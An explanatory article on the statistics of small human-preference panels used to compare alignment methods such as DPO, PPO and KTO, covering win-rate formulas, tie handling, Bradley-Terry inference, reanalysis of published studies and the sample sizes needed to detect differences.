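# How reliable are small-panel human preference comparisons between language model alignment methods?

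## What is a win rate, and how is it measured on dialogue?

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which people prefer one system's answer to another's. Researchers use it to compare language models on tasks that have no answer key, such as replying to "how do I ask my flatmate to move out?" Most people who see two replies side by side can pick the one they would rather have received. Researchers collect these choices over, say, a hundred prompts and report the percentage that favour one system.

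Papers on alignment methods, which are ways of training a model to answer as people want, often rest their main claim on win rates. The human evidence tends to come from only a handful of raters and one or two hundred prompts. How well this evidence supports the claim depends on what the win rate measures, which is less obvious than it looks.

### The methods under comparison

After its first round of training, a language model mostly just continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which a model completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then continues with unrelated web text. Further training turns such a model into an assistant.

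Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to make each word in a set of example answers more probable, given the prompt and the words before it.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the picked answer the higher score. The language model then writes new answers, and an algorithm adjusts it to increase their score minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. Early work mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step. PPO limits how far each update can move the model, and it needs another network to estimate how well a partly written answer will score. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists the need for this extra network among PPO's drawbacks.

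Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), takes the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers and skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It minimises one loss over the stored pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{start}}(y)}$$

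Here y_w is the preferred answer to a prompt, y_l is the rejected one, and 𝔼 is the average over all stored pairs. p_new(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y after that prompt, and p_start(y) is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, so g(y) measures how far training has raised or lowered that answer's probability. σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. The loss falls when training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Both probabilities can still drop, and Lambert describes how they often do during training, with the rejected answer's dropping further.

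Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The system draws N answers to a prompt, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. Rafailov and colleagues tested N up to 128. At that size the method is a strong competitor but impractical to deploy, because every query requires generating 128 answers.

All of these remain in use. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning slightly outperforms DPO in several controlled comparisons, but that teams keep using DPO because it is simple. He also reports that the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice of algorithm. If he is right about that, the differences between methods that a human panel has to detect will often be small.

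### Anthropic HH and its preferred answers

Many published comparisons on dialogue use Anthropic HH (for "helpful and harmless"), a public dataset of about 170,000 dialogues between a person and an AI assistant. Each dialogue ends in two answers and a label for the preferred one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the data was collected. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters, and at each turn picked one of two answers. For the helpful part, they picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, so users of the data treat the other one as preferred. Workers could also mark how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues threw out every comparison marked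 with the weakest preference, so the dataset contains no ties.

When Anthropic's team reviewed its crowdworkers to decide whom to keep, roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. On a sample of about 320 pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

In their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues compared each method's answers with the preferred answers in single-exchange test dialogues. These make a useful baseline because they already exist, stay the same for every method, and were each chosen by a person over an alternative. The team had no standard SFT model for this task, so they made one by fine-tuning on the preferred answers in the training data. A model that imitated such answers perfectly would score 50% against them, so any higher score is a gain over imitation.

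But "preferred" only means preferred to one other answer. In one preferred answer, the assistant replies "11" when asked for 7 plus 2. *SEAL* (2024), an analysis of errors in preference training, reports that 78% of the preferred answers in the dataset are helpful, only slightly more than the 70% of rejected answers that are. The harmless part of the dataset looks worse. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of its preferred answers and found 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the assistant declined or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to produce a usable reply, and 43.7% were harmful, but less so than the alternative.

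A win rate depends on how good the opponent is. A 60 per cent win rate against answers like these, written by models from 2022 or earlier, is a much smaller achievement than the same rate against a good current assistant. Readers can't tell from the percentage alone which one a paper has measured.

### One measurement, step by step

Suppose a team wants to know whether people prefer the answers of its DPO model to those of its SFT model.

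It starts by drawing prompts, say 100, from a part of the dataset that neither model saw in training. (There is a live alternative. Bai and colleagues had workers chat with two models at once and choose between their replies at every turn. The prompts are then more natural, but each rater writes their own, so no two people ever judge the same pair of answers.)

Next, each model answers each prompt. The team must choose a sampling temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each next word. At 0 the model always takes the most probable word, and at 1 it draws words in proportion to their probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues tried values between the two, because the best temperature may differ between methods. The team must also set a maximum length, which cuts off models that write long answers. Several of the DPO answers printed in Rafailov and colleagues' paper stop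 mid-sentence for this reason.

The team then removes the systems' names and shuffles the order, so that each model's answer appears as "A" about half the time. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw two models' replies as options A and B in random order. Some raters tend to prefer whichever answer they read first. With shuffling, this bias remains but adds noise instead of favouring one system. The experimenters also worried that workers might let a chatbot choose for them, so they ran the collected text through a detector that they knew to be error-prone.

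Studies differ in the question they use to compare responses. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues asked "Which response is more helpful?", although they put the question to GPT-4 in place of human raters. Bai and colleagues asked for the more helpful and honest answer. A fluent reply with an invented web address may win under the first wording and lose under the second.

The rater records a choice or, if the form allows it, a tie. The number of ties depends heavily on the form's design. Rafailov and colleagues ran a human study on summaries of forum posts, not dialogue, and asked raters to press an "I can't tell" button only when two texts were nearly identical. About 1% of judgments were ties. The same raters could well record many more ties on a form that presents "about equal" as an ordinary option.

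### Counting the ties

With the judgments in, the team has a number of wins, ties and losses, and two common ways to turn them into a percentage. One counts each tie as half a win:

$$\frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{ties} + \text{losses}}$$

The other drops ties and keeps only the decisive judgments:

$$\frac{\text{wins}}{\text{wins} + \text{losses}}$$

If a model has 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses, its win rate is 55% when ties count as half a win and 57% (40 out of 70) when ties are dropped.

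The two formulas always agree on which system is ahead, but they give different preference margins (distances from 50%), and the difference grows with the share of ties. With 25 wins, 60 ties and 15 losses, the half-tie figure is 55% and the decisive-only figure is 62.5%. Both are valid, but the half-tie figure covers all the prompts, while the decisive-only figure covers just those where raters saw a difference. A reader who applies the decisive-only figure to all the prompts will overestimate the improvement. This matters little when 1% of comparisons are ties, but it does matter at 30%, and readers can't convert one figure into the other unless the paper reports the number of ties.

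### Head to head, or against a shared reference

The team in the example compared its two models directly, which gives a head-to-head win rate. The usual alternative is to compare each model's answers with the same third set, such as the preferred answers in HH, and then compare the two win rates. A shared reference saves labour because five methods need five comparisons, while testing every pair would take ten. However, raters never see the two methods of interest side by side.

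Getting from two reference win rates to a head-to-head figure takes an assumption, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every competitor a single strength r and sets

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

RLHF reward models and the DPO loss use the same formula, with single answers as the competitors. The formula implies that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Suppose method A beats the reference 60% of the time and method B beats it 55% of the time. A's odds against the reference are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, and B's are 0.55/0.45 = 1.22. A's odds against B are then 1.5/1.22 = 1.23, a win rate of about 55%.

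Subtraction would have given the same answer here (60 − 55 + 50 = 55), but only because all the numbers are near 50%. For win rates of 90% and 80% against the reference, the Bradley-Terry model implies 69% head to head, while subtraction gives 60%. Some papers report Elo scores, which come from chess and express the same model in different units. Bai and colleagues convert between Elo scores and win rates with a formula in which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. On that scale, A is about 70 points above the reference and B about 35.

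The model's estimate of the head-to-head win rate can be badly wrong. Imagine 100 prompts on which raters are perfectly consistent. A and B both beat the reference on the same 55 prompts, A alone beats it on 5 more, and both lose on the remaining 40. The reference win rates are 60% and 55%, as before. A must beat B on the 5 prompts where only A beats the reference. On the other 95, we can't infer the order of A and B from the reference comparisons, so A's true win rate against B could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. Real systems will seldom reach these extremes, but the estimate of about 55% still rests on the model's assumption rather than on raters comparing A with B.

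*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) offers some evidence on how well the assumption suits HH. Zhang and Ranganath trained one model that scores each answer separately, as Bradley-Terry requires, and another that takes both answers together as input. On HH, the separate scorer identified the preferred answer 81% of the time and the joint model 85%. On OpenAssistant, a dataset whose answers come in an overall ranking, the separate scorer was right 83% of the time and the joint model 80%. This evidence is indirect because the labels came from a trained judge model and not directly from people, but it is a reason to prefer a head-to-head comparison on HH when the budget allows one.

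### Why measure a win rate at all

Teams could report other numbers, such as the average reward-model score or the share of stored pairs that a model ranks correctly. Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the only sound choice for anyone who has only preference data, and they prove a version of that claim.

The proof rests on two requirements. Start with the simplest case: one prompt, one answer from the model, one answer from the opponent. An evaluation should then go up whenever the probability that people prefer the model's answer goes up. The second requirement concerns mixtures. If a model gives one kind of answer 70% of the time and another kind 30% of the time, its score should be the 70/30 average of the scores for each kind, and the same should hold for mixtures of prompts and of opposing answers. Since any model on any set of prompts is a mixture of simplest cases, the two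 requirements leave only one form, a weighted average of preference probabilities:

$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\,p(y \text{ preferred to } y_0 \mid x)\,\right]$$

where x runs over prompts, y over the model's answers and y_0 over the opponent's. Ranking accuracy on stored pairs fails the mixture requirement, because it gives weight to answers that the model might never produce. The DPO loss has the same weakness. A model can learn to rank two stored answers correctly while it shifts probability towards some third, worse answer that appears nowhere in the data, and its loss improves as its win rate falls. Supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers does not maximise win rate either. Even in RLHF, whose objective comes closest to the win rate, the theoretical advantage did not carry over to their experiments, where it fell well short of what its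 objective promised. They blame the difficulty of the optimisation.

The argument seems right, with two qualifications. First, the theorem allows averaging any increasing function of the preference probability, and the choice of function can change the winner. Suppose raters prefer system A's answers with probability 0.6 on every prompt, while system B wins for certain on half the prompts and with probability 0.3 on the rest. B has the higher plain win rate, 65% to 60%. But A scores higher if we average the logarithms of the probabilities instead, because taking logarithms makes B's low probabilities count more heavily against it. The plain win rate is therefore a sensible convention. The second qualification matters more for small panels. The theorem concerns the true average over all prompts and answers, which a study can only estimate.

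### What the number averages over

Two of the three averages in the formula above are over sampled text, one over the model's answers and one over the opponent's. At any temperature above 0, a model would answer the same prompt differently on a second try, yet a small study typically judges only one answer per prompt. Lambert gives an idea of the size of this effect with figures from the team behind Olmo 3, an open language model. When the team repeated AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a model judge picks between answers, on the same trained model, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.24 points.

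The win rate is also an average over prompts, so a different hundred prompts would have given a different percentage. The percentage varies more when there are fewer prompts.

Zhang and Ranganath treat the preference probability as a property of whatever setting a team chooses for collecting judgments, which is reasonable for a theorem. In practice, this means the probability depends on who the raters are. Different raters may change the quantity being estimated as well as the estimate.

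The formula treats the model as fixed, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs. But a claim that DPO beats PPO is about methods, and the comparison tests only one checkpoint from each, produced by one run with one random seed. Lambert distinguishes the error in a checkpoint's score, which repeated testing reduces, from the effect of the seed, which can meaningfully change how good the checkpoint is. Adding prompts or raters doesn't reduce the seed's effect, and a team can see it only by training the model again.

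## What did the published human comparisons find, and how large were they?

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 and claimed that it matches or beats PPO at summarising forum posts and in dialogue. Human raters judged only the summaries, and GPT-4 judged the dialogue.

The dialogue results had no human ratings, and they also lacked a working PPO model. The team tried a publicly available PPO model trained on HH, but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it did better than the plain 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that their own training started from. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO. The paper's only human evidence on DPO against PPO therefore comes from the summaries.

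### The human study in the DPO paper

The team ran the study mainly to check whether GPT-4's choices match people's. To do that, they chose three systems of very different quality: one that had done well in earlier tests (DPO at temperature 0.25), one in the middle (the SFT model at 0.25) and one that had done badly (PPO at 1.0). They compared each with PPO at temperature 0, which was PPO's best setting. DPO and PPO had both started from the same SFT model, which makes the comparison between them cleaner than many.

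The raters were 25 volunteers, most of them computer scientists. They included Stanford students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, and some recent graduates and visitors. Each received an online survey with 25 comparisons. The team excluded one rater, who finished late, from the analysis.

The survey showed raters a forum post with two summaries and asked which one better captured the post's most important points. In the paper's example, someone complains about a boyfriend who fills a room with expensive toys and action figures. One summary gives his age as 30, which the post on the form never mentions, while the other sticks to the post. A rater who checks each detail will probably choose differently from one who reads for the gist, and the question doesn't specify which approach to use.

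With ties dropped, people preferred DPO to PPO at temperature 0 in 58% of 272 judgments. They preferred the SFT model to PPO at temperature 0 in 43% of 122 judgments, and PPO at temperature 1 to PPO at temperature 0 in 17% of 199.

Rafailov and colleagues print no measure of uncertainty for these figures, but a rough one is easy to work out. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated studies, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. If all the judgments were independent, the interval for DPO would run from 52% to 64%. That excludes an even split, though not by much. (The judgments are not independent, since each person made 25 of them and most pairs of summaries had two raters, so the honest interval is wider.)

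The SFT result is weaker. Its interval runs from 34% to 52% even on the favourable assumption, so the human data can't rule out that the SFT model's summaries were as good as PPO's. The study was too small to show a difference of that size.

The 17% win rate is the clearest of the three results but the least informative about training methods, because both sides used PPO and differed only in sampling temperature. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 moved the win rate 33 points away from an even split, while replacing PPO with DPO moved it 8 points. A careless choice of temperature could easily have hidden or reversed the difference between the methods.

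Rafailov and colleagues also used the human results to choose between two instructions for GPT-4 as a judge. Under the simpler one, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's only 47% of the time. Under the second, which also asked which summary was more concise, it preferred DPO's 54% of the time. They used the second for their main summarisation results because its win rates were generally closer to those from the human judges, a couple of dozen volunteers from one university.

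### How many people are behind each figure?

The paper gives the total number of volunteers but not how many worked on each comparison. The counts allow a fairly confident guess.

The team drew 150 pairs of summaries to compare DPO with PPO and assigned two people to each pair, which should give 300 judgments. They drew 100 pairs for PPO at temperature 1, again with two people each, for 200 judgments, and 125 pairs for SFT with one person each, for 125 judgments. At 25 judgments per volunteer, these totals need 12, 8 and 5 people, which add up to exactly 25. Each volunteer therefore seems to have worked on only one comparison.

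A footnote supports this reading. The DPO comparison has 275 judgments instead of 300 because one volunteer did not respond. This removed one full survey of 25 judgments from that comparison and none from the others. The resulting totals (275, 200 and 125) add up to 600, or 24 people with 25 judgments each.

If the inference is right, the 58% for DPO comes from 11 people, the 17% from eight, and the 43% for SFT from five. Each of the five SFT raters judged a different set of 25 pairs, so the data can't show whether a rater who rarely preferred the SFT model disliked its style or happened to get its worst summaries.

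With so few raters, one person can noticeably change the result. If one of the five SFT raters were replaced by someone who chose the SFT summary five more times out of 25, its win rate would rise from 43% to about 47%. The same replacement in the DPO comparison would move the result by a little under two points. The missing twelfth volunteer could have moved it about as much. DPO's 58% would have fallen to 56% if that person had chosen DPO in 8 of 25 pairs, or risen to 60% if they had chosen it in 20.

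None of this makes the study poor by the field's standards. Outsiders can reconstruct the headcount only because the team published its survey form, its sample sizes and a description of its raters, which many papers leave out.

### A panel that preferred PPO

A year later, another group reached the opposite conclusion about the two methods in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024). DPO was winning in academic comparisons, but the best-known commercial assistants of the time had used PPO, so the group suspected that researchers had been running PPO badly. Their version of PPO used much larger batches of answers for each update, rescaled the training signal to keep it stable, and slowly updated the starting model, which is normally kept frozen, to follow the model in training.

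They trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with both methods on Anthropic HH. They also tested an iterated form of DPO, in which the model generates new answers, a reward model selects the better ones, and the model is trained again on the resulting pairs. This makes DPO less dependent on stored answers.

People judged two match-ups. PPO against ordinary DPO ended with 45 wins for PPO, 26 ties and 29 wins for DPO. PPO against iterated DPO ended at 38, 29 and 33. Xu and colleagues conclude that PPO outperforms both. (The comparisons with the SFT model and with the dataset's preferred answers came from GPT-4 alone.)

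The human evaluation is described in a few lines of an appendix. Four people judged each pair of answers, but the appendix doesn't give the total number of participants, the number of prompts they saw, or how their four judgments were combined into one result. Each row adds up to 100, so the figures may be counts out of 100 pairs or percentages of some other total. The team sampled 100 prompts for its GPT-4 comparison and may have reused them for the human one, but that is a guess.

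The first reading treats the figures as counts from 100 pairs, with one combined verdict on each. Dropping ties leaves 45 wins for PPO and 29 losses, a win rate of 61%. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this lopsided if people had no preference overall, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. Here it is between 0.06 and 0.08, depending on which test is used, so the result leans towards PPO but doesn't meet the usual standard.

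If the percentages count each of the four people's choices on the 100 pairs separately, there were 400 judgments, with about 180 for PPO and 116 for DPO. A test that treats these as independent gives a p-value well below 0.001, which is stronger evidence of a difference than the other reading gives. But four people who read the same two answers tend to agree, at least when one answer is plainly better, so 400 such judgments contain less information than judgments on 400 different pairs. The actual strength of the evidence is somewhere between the two calculations, depending on how strongly the four raters agreed.

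For iterated DPO, how the counts are read makes little difference. With 38 wins against 33, the p-value is around 0.6. Quadrupling the counts and treating every judgment as independent still gives about 0.24. The human evaluation therefore does not show that PPO beats iterated DPO.

One paper's 58% for DPO and the other's 61% for PPO could both be correct for the particular models that people saw, because the studies differed in several ways. One used summaries and the other dialogue. They also used different underlying language models, PPO implementations and raters, and neither group evaluated the other's checkpoints. Each result is only weak evidence about whether DPO or PPO is better in general, and the two point in opposite directions.

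### A panel with error bars

A third comparison from the same period, published in *KTO* (2024), reports its uncertainty. The paper introduced a method that learns from single answers marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need matched pairs. To compare it with DPO, the experimenters sampled 256 conversations from the OpenAssistant test set and had two versions of Mistral 7B, one trained with each method, write the next reply.

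Raters from an outside annotation company chose between a model's reply and the answer stored in the dataset. They skipped anything that needed specialist knowledge, such as programming questions, which left 214 comparisons for each method. They preferred the KTO model's reply 72.9% of the time (±5.3 points) and the DPO model's reply 62.1% of the time (±5.7 points). These margins are for 90% intervals, which are narrower than the 95% intervals most readers will expect.

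The gap of nearly 11 points is statistically significant at the 0.05 level. A simple calculation that treats the two sets of judgments as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.02. When GPT-4 judged the same match-ups, the gap was 5 points and not significant, so the human judgments are the paper's best evidence that KTO beats DPO on these conversations.

However, raters compared KTO and DPO only with this shared reference, not with each other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two win rates imply that KTO would beat DPO about 62% of the time. The sample is also narrower than it seems, because it leaves out the specialist questions and so represents only general conversation.

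### The three studies side by side

The table below presents all seven human results in comparable form. The last column gives a 95% interval, calculated as if every judgment were independent. For Xu and colleagues, the calculation assumes 100 pairs with one verdict each.

| Study | Match-up | Raters | Pairs judged | Judgments per pair | Win rate, ties dropped | Simple 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
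| Rafailov and colleagues | DPO against PPO, temperature 0 | 11 (inferred) | 150 | 2 for most | 58% | 52–64% |
| Rafailov and colleagues | SFT against PPO, temperature 0 | 5 (inferred) | 125 | 1 | 43% | 34–52% |
| Rafailov and colleagues | PPO, temperature 1, against PPO, temperature 0 | 8 (inferred) | 100 | 2 | 17% | 12–22% |
| Xu and colleagues | PPO against DPO | not stated | not stated | 4 | 61% | 50–72% |
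| Xu and colleagues | PPO against iterated DPO | not stated | not stated | 4 | 54% | 42–65% |
| *KTO* | KTO against dataset answers | not stated | 214 | apparently 1 | 73% | 67–79% |
| *KTO* | DPO against dataset answers | not stated | 214 | apparently 1 | 62% | 56–69% |

Two of the seven intervals include 50%, and a third has 50% as an endpoint. The results far from 50% are a temperature effect and two wins over stored dataset answers. Three rows directly compare models preference-trained by different methods, and of these only DPO's win over PPO has an interval that excludes 50%. That interval is two points away from 50% and relies on an assumption we know to be false.

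In each paper, the raters preferred the method that the paper argues for: DPO in the paper that introduced it, PPO in the paper that defended it, and KTO in the paper that introduced it. This can happen without misconduct, because people write papers about methods that worked for them, tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, and are less likely to publish disappointing results. Published win rates are therefore not a random sample of the comparisons that researchers have run.

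*Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach* (2023) describes a design in which raters scored texts instead of choosing between them. Each task had a panel of six, recruited to differ in education, gender, region and occupation. Three of the six scored each text, and the researchers averaged their scores. On one task, the texts were replies to people in distress, and the raters had to imagine being the person asking for help. An average can hide disagreement, because scores of 3, 3 and 3 have the same mean as scores of 1, 3 and 5.

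The same paper's annotators reported spending about 40 seconds on each text, and they earned two to three times their local minimum wage. At that speed, comparing two answers takes about 80 seconds, so a 25-pair survey like the Stanford one would take a little over half an hour, and three people could each judge 170 pairs in under four hours. Long or technical answers take longer, and somebody has to recruit and brief the raters. But at this rate the judging costs little compared with training several language models, so the price of raters' time seems a poor explanation for panels this small.

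Some alignment papers do report formal significance tests, though sometimes on verdicts given by a model instead of people. *MACPO* (2024), which trains a strong model with weaker models as its teachers, applies a sign test, which counts only wins and losses, to comparisons judged by GPT-4. On a set of safety prompts, the MACPO model beat a rival that learns by grading its own answers, with 44% wins to 18% losses. If those are counts out of 100, the p-value is about 0.001. Xu and colleagues' human panel gave PPO almost the same number of wins, 45, but with 29 losses, and the p-value was many times larger. A hundred comparisons are enough to detect a large difference between two systems, but they tell us little when competent methods produce answers of similar quality, as is usually the case when researchers compare DPO with PPO.

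### How typical are these panels?

Two large audits from 2026 let us compare these studies with common practice. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined human evaluation at the main computational linguistics conferences.

The researchers began with all 9,172 papers that these conferences published from 2023 to 2025. A keyword search for tasks such as dialogue and summarisation left 8,408. They then used three language models to classify each remaining paper by whether it studied the generation of longer free-form text and whether it included human evaluation. By majority vote, 3,620 papers met the first criterion and 1,891 met both. From those 1,891, the researchers drew 356 papers from 2024 and 2025 to read themselves. They excluded 72 that did not belong, which left 284.

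Five people coded these papers against a list of 37 questions, 20 of which concern details a reader would need to repeat the study. The coders gave credit for any mention of a detail, even an inadequate one. When a paper contained several human evaluations, they coded the first one.

Among papers that gave the number of annotators, the median was three, which was also the most common number (32%), followed by two (20%). The median sample was 170 items, with a range from 10 to 23,040. None of the 284 papers had used a power analysis, which calculates in advance how many judgments a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Mei and colleagues found no consistent method for choosing sample sizes. The custom of using three annotators and one or two hundred items seems to come from earlier papers.

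The DPO study is large by this standard. It had 24 usable raters, eight times the median, and covered 375 pairs of summaries, although each of its three match-ups had a sample slightly below the median of 170. The KTO comparison, with 214 items per method, is a little above the median. It is also unusual in reporting intervals, since only 9% of the audited papers reported any statistical measure of confidence in their human results. Omissions like those of Xu and colleagues were more common, with 23% of papers leaving out the number of annotators and 15% leaving out the number of items.

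The typical paper mentioned only 7 of the 20 details, and none mentioned all 20. About half explained the task guidelines given to annotators. Only 6% filtered out low-quality responses, for instance with questions that catch inattentive raters, and 22% described any procedure to ensure quality. Of the papers in which several people judged the same material, about half reported how often the raters agreed. Only 19% of papers discussed the limitations of their human evaluation.

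The audit also found that about 29% of papers gave no information about their raters. Of the rest, half used raters described as subject experts, 31% used students, and 13% used the papers' own authors. Using authors is a particular worry when comparing methods, because an author who has spent months reading a model's output may recognise its style even without labels.

These figures don't apply perfectly to alignment research. Many papers on training methods appear at general machine-learning conferences, which the audit did not cover. Only 22% of the human evaluations it coded used pairwise comparison, and the rest asked for yes-or-no judgments, scores, categories or rankings. Habits at those conferences are probably not very different, though, because the authors are often the same people.

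Mei and colleagues also report that human evaluation is in decline, a finding that needs some care. Their yearly counts show that the share of long-form generation papers with human evaluation was about 61% in 2023 and 66% in 2024, and then fell to 43% in 2025. Over the same three years, the number of such papers with human evaluation nearly doubled, from 446 to 872. It also held steady at around a fifth of all papers at these conferences. What happened is that research on text generation grew enormously, and most of the growth came from papers that don't ask people to judge the output. (The counts come from the language models' votes, which let in a fair number of papers that didn't qualify, so the levels are less certain than the direction.)

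Model judges have filled at least part of the gap. About half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read in full used one. Human panels increasingly check these judges, as the Stanford volunteers checked GPT-4 in 2023. At EMNLP, one of the largest conferences in the sample, the share of papers that had people and a model judge assess the same qualities was 4% in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. These figures from one conference are too erratic to call a trend, though the audit found an increase overall. Papers that used their panel to check a judge did not describe it noticeably better than other papers did. That is a problem because any error in a small panel carries over to every result the approved judge then produces.

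The second audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), covers a longer period. The researchers searched papers in the same field from 2018 to 2025 for terms such as "human evaluation" in the title or abstract. They then used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract the details of 2,667 separate annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. On 72 tasks that people had coded by hand, the model matched the agreed answers about as well as individual human coders matched each other.

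Papers usually reported how they had recruited annotators (90%) and how many items the annotators had seen (86%), but rarely reported whether the annotators had received training (19%) or how well they knew the language (24%). The other audit found that 65% of papers gave no information about the recruitment platform, but that is a narrower measure, since a paper that says "we recruited students" describes its recruitment in broad terms without naming a platform. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that their percentages may be too high for the field as a whole because their search favoured papers that advertise their human annotation.

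Their most relevant finding for win rates is that researchers who collected human judgments to evaluate a model's output documented their work less thoroughly than those who collected them to build a dataset, in every part of the period. The evaluators more often left out how they had found, trained and paid their annotators, and how they had controlled quality. Reporting improved from 2018 to 2021 and then more slowly, despite a checklist on responsible research that the conferences introduced in 2022. Over the same years, collecting judgments for model evaluation became much more common and grew faster than collecting them for datasets.

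## How many judgments does it take to tell two methods apart?

If people truly prefer one method's answers 55% of the time, a study needs about 800 judgments to have a good chance of detecting the preference. At 60% it needs about 200, and at 70% about 50. These figures apply only if each judgment is independent. In real panels the same few people judge many items, so the judgments are not fully independent and the figures are minimums. Many published panels are too small even by these minimums.

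### False alarms and missed differences

A test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is that people have no preference overall and the true win rate is 50%. Even if that is true, the observed win rate from 100 judgments will typically be off by about 5 points. When there is no preference, about 5% of studies will still give a significant result (a p-value below 0.05), which is a false alarm.

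The opposite error is to miss a preference that exists. Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80% or 90%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 65% of all people prefer dialogue system B to system A. A study that asks 100 people has more than 80% power to detect this preference, but a study that asks 25 has only about 30% and will usually miss it.

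Power depends on an assumed true win rate, which the team should choose before collecting data. Card and colleagues warn against calculating power afterwards from the observed win rate, because this only restates the p-value. For example, a result exactly on the border of significance always has a calculated power of about 50%.

### Where the numbers come from

Suppose a team collects n independent judgments and drops the ties. If the true win rate is 50%, the observed win rate has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, which is 5 points for 100 judgments.

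For samples of this size, the observed win rate roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, so about 5% of results fall more than 1.96 standard deviations from the centre in either direction. A result is therefore significant at the 5% level if it differs from 50% by at least 1.96 × 0.5/√n. With 100 judgments, the cutoff is 59.8%, so a method needs at least 60 wins.

Now suppose the true win rate is 0.5 + δ, where δ is the preference margin. The observed win rates from repeated studies then centre on 0.5 + δ, with almost the same spread as before. If that centre were at the cutoff, half of the studies would be significant. For 80% of them to be significant, the centre has to be 0.84 standard deviations beyond the cutoff, and for 90% it has to be 1.28.

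The margin has to cover both distances:

$$\delta = (z_{\text{significance}} + z_{\text{power}}) \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Solving for n gives

$$n = \frac{(z_{\text{significance}} + z_{\text{power}})^2}{4\,\delta^2}$$

With z-values of 1.96 and 0.84, this comes to about 1.96/δ² (the repeated 1.96 is a coincidence). For 90% power it is about 2.63/δ², the rule that Lee (2026) recommends in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*

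| True win rate | Margin | Decisive judgments for 80% power | Decisive judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 2 points | 4,906 | 6,567 |
| 55% | 5 points | 785 | 1,051 |
| 60% | 10 points | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 15 points | 87 | 117 |
| 70% | 20 points | 49 | 66 |

Because the margin is squared, halving it quadruples the number of judgments. The formula is an approximation, but other methods give similar results. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether language models favour their own answers, gives about 114 observations to detect a 65% win rate at 90% power, compared with 117 in the table.

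The table counts only decisive judgments, so a team that allows ties has to collect more. Ties are also most common between closely matched models, which already take the most judgments to tell apart. In the data that Lee analysed from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two models, the median tie rate was 11% across pairs of models and 21% among closely matched pairs. At 21%, a team needs nearly 1,000 judgments to get 785 decisive ones.

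Comparing each method with a shared reference takes even more judgments. In the earlier example, two methods beat the reference 60% and 55% of the time, which implied a head-to-head win rate of about 55%. Detecting the 5-point gap with 80% power takes about 1,530 judgments per method, or 3,060 in total, compared with 785 for a direct comparison. Each method needs about twice as many judgments as the direct comparison because both win rates contain sampling error. Using the same prompts for both methods lowers the total, because a prompt with a weak reference answer tends to raise both win rates. If the correlation between the two sets of outcomes were 0.5, the total would halve to about 1,530, still twice as many as a direct comparison needs. The shared reference therefore saves labour only when a team has many methods to compare or wants to know about large gaps.

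### What a fixed budget can detect

Most teams know how many judgments they can collect and need to know how large a difference they could detect. At 80% power, the formula gives a smallest detectable margin of about 1.4/√n above a 50% win rate, where n is the number of judgments. A study with 100 judgments can detect a true win rate of about 64% or more, and one with 50 can detect about 70% or more. The audit by Mei and colleagues found a median of 170 items in published human evaluations. With one decisive, independent judgment per item, a study of that size could detect a true win rate of about 61% or more.

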